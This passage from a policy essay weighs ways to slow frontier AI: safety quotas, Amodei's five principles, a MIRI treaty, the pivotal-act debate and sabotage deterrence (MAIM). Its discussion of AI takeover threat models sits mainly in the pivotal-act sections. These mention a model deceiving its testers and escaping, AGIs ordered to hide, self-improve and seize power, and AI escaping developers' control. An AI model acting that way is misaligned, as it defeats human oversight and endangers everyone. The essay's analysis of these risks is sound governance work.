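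Risk limits would also be easier than quotas for a hostile or corrupt government to abuse. An official could punish a disfavoured company by declaring its safety measures inadequate, and it would be hard to prove that the judgment was biased. A quota is the same percentage for every company, and auditors can check whether each one has met it.

By November the project had turned against risk limits for the time being. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably win approval for dangerous models. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. He prefers an immediate stopgap, such as a six-month wait before companies use a new model for AI research, or a strict cap on their spending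 on computing power for that research.

Quotas and waiting periods avoid many of these judgments, but they still require reliable records. A company could obey the rules on the computers that auditors see and break them on others. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the results.

### Amodei's five principles

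The law that Amodei outlined in November combines a fixed waiting period with powers that depend on official judgment. It has five principles, as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. They disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
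2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators check that a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
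5. Models that reach certain levels of capability cannot go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Several of these rules would apply before release, so they would cover a model like the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

A government could use the power to block a model to prevent a disaster, but it could also misuse that power. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give the government this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

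The speed limit has to distinguish dangerous uses of AI in AI research from ordinary ones. For years, Anthropic and other companies have used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, without anyone understanding how they worked. Amodei would use a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to separate the dangerous uses from the ordinary ones.

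Suppose a new model could build a better one in 30 days. A 60-day wait after each generation would reduce the number possible in 360 days from 12 to four. If each generation took 300 days to build, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by only a fifth.

The rule thus has its greatest effect when AI is improving fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If that model is nearly as good as the new one, they lose much less time than the simple calculation suggests.

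Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he calls the best safety practices that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate". Both think liability alone is not enough. A company would not be around to pay damages for the worst catastrophes, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them.

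### Slow legislatures and existing powers

A drawback of relying on legislation is that it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

Legislators can partly make up for this by letting an agency adjust the details. Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period without a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could slow its companies now with little preparation, though some measures might need approval from Congress. The project recommends trying a safety quota of 5% to 20% so that officials and companies learn how to run one before they need it urgently.

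The European Union already has a law with penalties, the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. But the Act does not limit how fast AI capabilities may grow, and whether it applies to testing before release is still disputed.

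Federal legislation has largely stalled in the United States. Stanton reports that Republicans have followed Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects a veto, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

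States have moved sooner than the federal government, which for now leaves the leading companies to police themselves under the White House accord. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June plan would turn recent and pending measures in California, New York and Illinois into a national framework, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, and urging Congress to act before it adjourned.

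### When China does not join

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so it could slow American ones only for as long as the government was willing to let their lead shrink. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so Chinese companies would have less to learn from if American models stopped improving.

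The United States also has about nine times as much computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. More chips allow more experiments and, as AI takes over research, more AI researchers. Amodei would protect the advantage by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and cracking down on distillation.

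A slowdown could even widen the American lead over China if companies used the time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If they race ahead, China might steal each new model soon after they build it. If China came close to overtaking them during a slowdown, the government could let them speed up again.

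These arguments support a slowdown lasting months, perhaps a year. Whether that is enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about this. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible to show that the country was serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

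### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development well short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They expect those two countries to persuade most others to join by offering security and access to permitted AI, or by threatening sanctions.

The treaty's main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models.

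Inspectors can enforce this limit because frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would initially need physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

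A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself, because better methods let developers get the same results with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

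If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI project. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. The restrictions would end once conditions were safe enough, which might mean that researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that worked.

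Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have large drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. If the chips were kept, a country that abandoned the treaty could also resume development quickly. If they were destroyed, resuming might take a decade longer, but everyone would lose the AI they already use.

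The treaty would also give governments new powers over computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. Yudkowsky points out that countries have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. But dangerous AI research is harder to define than uranium enrichment, so a government that could ban it would have considerable freedom to decide what counted. The case for accepting this risk is stronger if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

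The design may already be becoming outdated. Its limits apply mainly to training, and the researchers warn that governments would need more intrusive controls on running models once AI could do much of the work of AI research. That point is now much closer, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The researchers also concede that there is not yet enough political will for the full treaty, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

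In June 2026 OpenAI also said that an international organisation should eventually be able to coordinate a slowdown of frontier development. The United States and China have arranged much less so far. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not let either check what the other was training.

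## The case for one safe project stopping all others

MIRI's treaty would need the consent of the United States, China and most other countries. Before Yudkowsky began advocating legal restrictions, he described a plan in which the first project to build a powerful AI it could control would use that AI, without anyone's consent, to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He calls such a step a pivotal act.

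### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is strict so that researchers can't call easy safety work pivotal just because it might help indirectly. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

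A pivotal act does not have to harm anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 27 years of thinking time per day to work on alignment. But most of the debate concerns acts that forcibly stop other projects.

The idea predates the spread of the term "pivotal act", which began around 2020, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. MIRI (2017) had already published a strategy for ending the "acute risk period", the time when somebody might build an AI that destroys the world. It recommended a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning one with only the capabilities needed for the job. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained this after some readers took the phrase to mean an AGI with as little safety work as possible. It also explained that MIRI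 was not planning to build the AGI.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI. He did not propose doing this, and thought it would be needlessly hard to build an AI that could hunt down every chip in the world safely. He expected every real pivotal act he knew of to remain politically unacceptable, so he chose an example that slightly overstated the power required and that he could honestly say he didn't advocate.

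He uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He doubts that a method would stop the next developer from destroying the world if it could not produce a safe AI powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. He points out that a sponge is safe, but building one would not stop a careless competitor from catching up six months later.

Yudkowsky also argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop all other projects but need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. If people could stop the other projects without a powerful AI, they could do it now. Otherwise, the AI will have to find a plan that people couldn't have found themselves, and they won't be able to foresee all its effects.

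### The argument and what it needs

The argument for a pivotal act has five premises:

1. Several projects will become able to build an AI that could kill everyone.
2. At least one of them will be careless.
3. One careless project is enough, because nobody could defend against its AI.
4. Persuasion and law will come too late to stop it.
5. An AI limited to one large task is easier to make safe than an AI trusted with everything.

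The conclusion is that the first project able to build such a limited AI should use it to stop the others.

The first premise is that dangerous capability will spread. Yudkowsky expected five more projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, and ever smaller groups to be able to do so as chips and methods improved. The premise looks sound for today's frontier companies, which are close in capability, but less certain for small groups. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of Yudkowsky's essay, notes that the resources needed to train frontier models have grown exponentially since 2022. It concludes that governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious about it.

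The second premise becomes more likely to be true as the number of projects grows. But the project that plans to stop the others might be the careless one, and Karnofsky's warning that developers will overrate their own safety applies to it too.

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre says that for the third premise to be true, either attack must be easier than defence, or a small advantage in intelligence must outweigh a large disadvantage in resources. The means of attack must also be cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons are very hard to defend against, but they are expensive and difficult to make, so only about nine countries have them. Tyre expects powerful AI to meet the conditions, because an attacker can choose the weakest front and each new technology may open another. One reader objected that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed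 to defeat it. Tyre replied that countries rarely try to annihilate each other, while AI systems might.

The fourth premise is a political forecast. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that agreements among powerful developers would only gain time unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, and Yudkowsky has since argued for a worldwide ban, which makes sense only if a ban has some chance of taking effect in time.

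The fifth premise compares the difficulty of building an AI that can be trusted with everything with that of building a limited one. The first would need to want what is good for humanity, because nobody could correct it later, while the second would only need to do its job and let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky considered the limited AI less hopeless, but he thought researchers were on course to fail at both. He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

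Even if all five premises are true, the argument contains no plan for a company that cannot build the limited AI. It is about what a safe and very powerful AI would be used for, assuming somebody has one.

### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rejected the idea that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one would probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he thought that a company would do harm merely by intending such an attack, long before it had the power to carry it out.

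A company that planned to stop all other AI projects would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, its employees would know each other less well, and they might suspect anyone who disagreed with the plan of wanting to betray it. The chief executive would also have reason to worry that staff willing to override other people's rights for the greater good might one day do the same to the company. If the company got its powerful AI, its employees would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, which would make rash decisions more likely.

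Rivals would learn of the plan too, because people change jobs and talk. They would then expect the winner of the race to invade their property, and might fear being hurt if the attack went wrong. They would also expect the winner to take some control of the future and impose its own theory of AI safety. This would give them more reason to hurry and take risks. In Conitzer's game, the plan would increase the loss to a player who refrains while the other starts, making it even harder to hold back.

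Critch also thought the argument was wrong to conclude that, because somebody must stop dangerous projects, the leading AI company must do it alone. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and they can help bring in regulation.

He thought humanity should develop ways of forcibly disabling AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped its developers' control or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he objected to AI companies planning to develop or use these capabilities themselves. Using an AGI to disable the hardware would add another danger, because the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its developers had not noticed.

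Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such a plan, and many more who joked about it. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share their view.

### The replies to Critch

The sharpest reply to Critch's hope for regulation compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or infectious in order to study them. The world had not banned this research, even though most people understand why a plague is frightening, scientists have shown that they can make dangerous pathogens, and there are plenty of ideas for regulating the work. The critics argued that AI would be harder to ban because its dangers are harder to see and it makes far more money. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, as that should be much simpler.

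The American record partly supports the critics. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the Senate that each government policy for overseeing risky pathogen research had taken years to develop, and that officials had been revising these policies for more than twenty years. A 2014 halt to federal funding covered only three types of pathogen. Evidence of danger led to real oversight, but that pace would be far too slow if a careless AI project were a few months behind a careful one.

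A dangerous virus threatens people, but an AI that could overthrow a government also threatens the power of the officials who would have to regulate it, a difference that favours Critch. The critic who first pressed the comparison conceded about a year later that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, and so the prediction deserved less credit. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and six companies have signed the White House accord. Outsiders do respond to demonstrations, but nothing they have done so far would stop a determined competitor.

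Another objection was that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the chance of getting all the major governments to act together. If acting alone were a hundred times more likely to succeed, a hostile company culture might be worth accepting. Critch answered that such estimates ignore the preparation the act would require. A company would have to prepare for years, and it would frighten its rivals throughout that time.

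A company now considering a pacing agreement would have good reason to refuse if it thought another signatory planned to shut it down by force. Some critics doubted that this fear mattered much, because companies already had plenty of reasons to race. Their argument was more plausible in 2022, when no frontier company had offered to slow down.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger if nobody acts. Suppose that an attempted pivotal act has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise changes nothing. If the risk without the attempt is 90%, making the attempt lowers it to 84%. If the risk without it is 10%, the attempt raises it to 36%. In general, if *d* is the risk without an attempt, then the attempt reduces the risk only if

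chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of success < *d* ÷ (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 90%, the attempt is worth making even if it is almost nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to succeed. If *d* is 10%, it is worth making only if it is more than nine times as likely to succeed as to cause a catastrophe. Critch argues that planning for the attempt may itself raise *d*, even if the company never gets to make it.

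Some people take the middle position that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a responsible developer who turned out to be capable of one should go ahead. They argue that its capability would mean that others were probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to prevent the situation. But if several developers followed this rule, the one that most overestimated its own AI's safety might well act first, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

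### A process in place of an act

Critch agreed that humanity needs to change course, but thought it should do so through a "pivotal process" carried out by many people and institutions. His example was a worldwide "immune system" for AI, in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal process if several companies and governments designed the parts and installed them in their own territories, but a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone.

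Critch thought a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. It might also be easier, because nobody would need to assemble a team willing to attack everyone else, and other countries would be less alarmed. But it would require a lot of coordination, and he did not claim that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening an effective measure would be.

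MIRI's treaty addresses some of these questions through inspections and penalties, though for a different kind of process. It is still coercive, but the participating governments could monitor each other, while a company acting alone would be accountable to nobody.

A process can also fail in more places. If it has five steps that must all succeed, and each has an 80% chance, the whole process has only a 33% chance of succeeding. This objection is weaker against measures that would each reduce the risk somewhat even if the others failed, such as those that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Safe AI systems could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the dangers of unsafe ones. They could also take up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow, such as unclaimed resources and easy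 opportunities to gain power.

Christiano's approach depends on AI becoming useful for safety work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* finds that events have supported his view so far, because AI has improved gradually and works closely with people. One commenter objected that danger can rise suddenly even if AI improves gradually. Several generations of a model might seem harmless before one became just capable enough to deceive its testers and escape.

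### Whether one project could do it

Gradual progress also makes a pivotal act harder. Yudkowsky imagined an AI far ahead of anything that could oppose it. If the leader is only a few months ahead, its rivals will have AI systems nearly as good, and can use them for defence. The leader would have to stop projects in several countries without being much more capable than they are. An attempt might fail, or lead to a nuclear war. The leader could wait for a more powerful AI, but its rivals would improve theirs in the meantime.

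This seems to weaken the third premise as well. If the first AI to attack would win, a careful project could attack first and carry out its pivotal act. If the first attack would not win, a careless project's AI could not take over that way. But an attack might be possible only if it killed a terrible number of people. A ruthless leader might accept those deaths while a decent one hesitated, so the project most likely to attack might be the one people should least want to do it.

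Solving alignment would not remove this danger. The first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, and each additional owner might order an AGI to hide, improve itself and seize power. If each owner independently has a 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one does within 20 years is 33% with two owners and 98% with 20. Owners might deter each other, as nuclear powers have done, and that would lower the yearly figure. But nuclear deterrence has only had to work among a handful of countries. This is an argument for keeping the number of AGIs small, which the first few governments to have one could try to do together, in a collective pivotal act.

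Even burning every GPU would halt AI development only temporarily, because chip factories would make more. If the factories were destroyed too, governments would rebuild them, and would probably be more hostile than before. To make the halt last, somebody would have to monitor chip production and large computers everywhere for years or decades. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors whom governments have agreed to admit would do this. A single project would have to do it against governments' wishes, so it would have to defeat their armed forces or win them over, in effect becoming a world government.

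Christiano similarly argued that a company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate anything else, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world secretly, and how forcefully governments would respond to the possibility. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states and companies might strike first merely because they believed a rival was making progress towards AGI. A known plan to disable everyone else's computers would give them another reason.

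A project that shut down all its competitors might still not gain much time. In an October 2024 essay that LessWrong lists under *Pivotal Acts*, Thomas Cederborg argued that such a project could face time pressure from within. For example, its members might disagree about how long to wait before building a more powerful AI, or about who should control it.

These requirements make the fifth premise harder to believe. The AI would have to work all over the world, overcome resistance from governments and keep doing both for years. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while people actively keep it so. The AI's developers could not rehearse the act repeatedly to find out what goes wrong, because other people would notice the first attempt.

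*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* is more hopeful about limited AI. Companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest, so a model could be very good at some kinds of safety research without being equally good at taking over the world. Current models can also do expert work in computer security that a person can follow once the model explains it. Commenters replied that each new generation of models still tends to improve at almost everything. People might also need months or years to understand an AI's design for a new technology, and a rival could catch up in that time.

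Specialised models of this kind are better suited to Christiano's measures than to a pivotal act. A model can help researchers find flaws in other models without being able to overpower a government. A model that has to stop every other AI project in the world would need that ability, so its developers would have to trust it almost as much as an AI in charge of everything.

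## The case for states threatening sabotage

A state without a powerful AI can still use its spies, hackers and missiles to stop a rival's AI project before anyone has built a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and that these threats could keep all of them from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack.

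### Two fears and a ladder

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls it, the rival could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, including countries that took no part in the race. The state therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even the rival's allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

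The most concerning activity, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, is recursive self-improvement with no human involvement, which the paper calls "intelligence recursion". A lead of a few months matters little while people do the research. If AI did it much faster, the same lead might let the leader get too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation. States begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

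Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage is already the default, although no government has announced it. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and most companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state. They deny that they are advocating attacks. They want states to make an existing danger more predictable by explaining which projects they would not tolerate, building data centres far from cities, and finding ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

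This strategy appeals mainly because it can begin without trust. A government that expects to win the race has little reason to sign a treaty, but it may accept inspections if it would otherwise lose its project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject a complaint by researchers at the think tank RAND that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. The strength of their argument depends on the state's evidence that its rival is making such a bid.

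### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI has none of them to the same degree.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missile launch | No single event, because AI improves in small steps |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | Research may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge its danger |
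| Identity of the attacker | Clear | Possibly untraceable |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Risk of losing control of the weapon | Low | Substantial for advanced AI |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would happen | Governments have not yet accepted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these differences don't matter, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would act before its rival built a superintelligence, so it would not need forces that could survive an attack by one. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They aim only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can arrange something more stable.

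*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, helps explain why the threat has to come early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* first considers a nuclear power deciding whether to strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking. The state gains by striking only if the prize is worth more than

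*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π.

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and π is 10%, the prize would have to exceed 910. If π rises to 50%, the prize only has to exceed 102. A nuclear power whose arsenal can survive an attack therefore gives its enemy a strong reason to wait, and does not have to strike first itself.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is dangerous. If the leader controlled its AGI, it would dominate the other side so completely that nobody could retaliate. If it lost control, both sides would be ruined, so in either case a threat to respond afterwards would not deter the leader. But acting beforehand means attacking a country based on a forecast, before it has attacked anyone.

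Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. Fear of further losses may still deter a government in that case, but the lower rungs of the ladder are meant as warnings, and a government whose project fails mysteriously may blame bad luck or the wrong country.

### What each side can see

Threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can detect a dangerous project in time to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), defines the time available as the "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that its rivals will tolerate. If breakout takes three months, a rival that needs two months to notice and another two to respond will be too late.

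Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. New algorithms are even harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-R1, which had cost much less than its American equivalents, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Developers can also improve an existing model with much less computing power than they needed to train it. A spy with enough access to measure a company's progress can probably steal its research too, so the company will struggle to believe that the spy only wants to check its progress.

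Barnett and Scher note that for threats of sabotage to work, AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but insecure enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. A company that improved its security for good reasons could make its country's rivals more nervous.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would have enough time to act, because in most forecasts AI would take months or years to get from recursion to superintelligence. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to open their data centres to inspection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, since a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but needs them to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten to sabotage something easier to monitor, such as projects that are not dangerous, but its rival would probably see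 that as blackmail.

States could agree to measures that reduce the problem. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. States could also dismantle some data centres to lengthen the breakout time. With enough of these measures, deterrence would turn into something like the treaty MIRI wants. Hendrycks and Khoja would count that as a success.

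### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help would clearly justify disruption. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could respond. A country might also approach that point gradually, as Russia and China have approached other red lines, with no step large enough to justify an attack. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and nobody has treated any particular percentage of AI-written code as a provocation.

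A more exact rule might be easier to enforce but less useful. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for automated AI research. Even supporters of red lines saw that the more precisely a rule defines a threshold, for example as a score on a certain test, the less closely it tracks the danger people are worried about.

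Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that NATO never would.

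These examples differ from AI because a country can stay well away from attacking a power grid without giving up anything it does every day, whereas an AI company cannot avoid AI research. An ordinary improvement in a model's programming ability also makes the model better at building other models. If the line is vague, cautious companies may stop useful work while bolder ones assume that nobody will act.

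MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have longer to respond, but the world would lose some of the benefits of safe AI.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The threat of sabotage alone will deter a government that badly wants its project to succeed only if the sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose the government values success at 100 and the project costs 10. It expects to gain by trying unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival must also threaten a punishment that the government would count as a loss of more than 40. MIRI expects states to face this problem, because developers can restart their work and move it elsewhere. To make the threat strong enough, states might have to threaten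 targets that have nothing to do with AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

The RAND researchers point out that a government that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the government carries on, because they make the most dangerous methods less attractive and force the government to divert money from research to protection.

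*Against racing to AGI* argues that although deterrence might slow AI for a while, it probably could not do so permanently. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will depend less on a few enormous data centres. Companies may also use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that saboteurs would exploit. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, states will have only missile strikes left to threaten.

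### Attacks on weapons programmes

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it. They also show how easily an attacker can misjudge its target.

In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The plant was producing again within months. American aircraft bombed it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry that was taking much of the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing civilians on board. Together the attacks left German physicists without enough heavy water for a working reactor. But the attacks probably did little to delay a German bomb because, unknown to the Allies, Germany had decided in 1942 not to make an all-out attempt to build one.

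On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though some of his former colleagues dispute his account of the programme. Iraq now had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, but by the time of the 1991 Gulf War it was close to being able to build a bomb.

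It is therefore hard to say how many years of delay the attack caused. Defenders of the attack can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but without the attack it might have kept drifting towards a weapon without ever committing to one.

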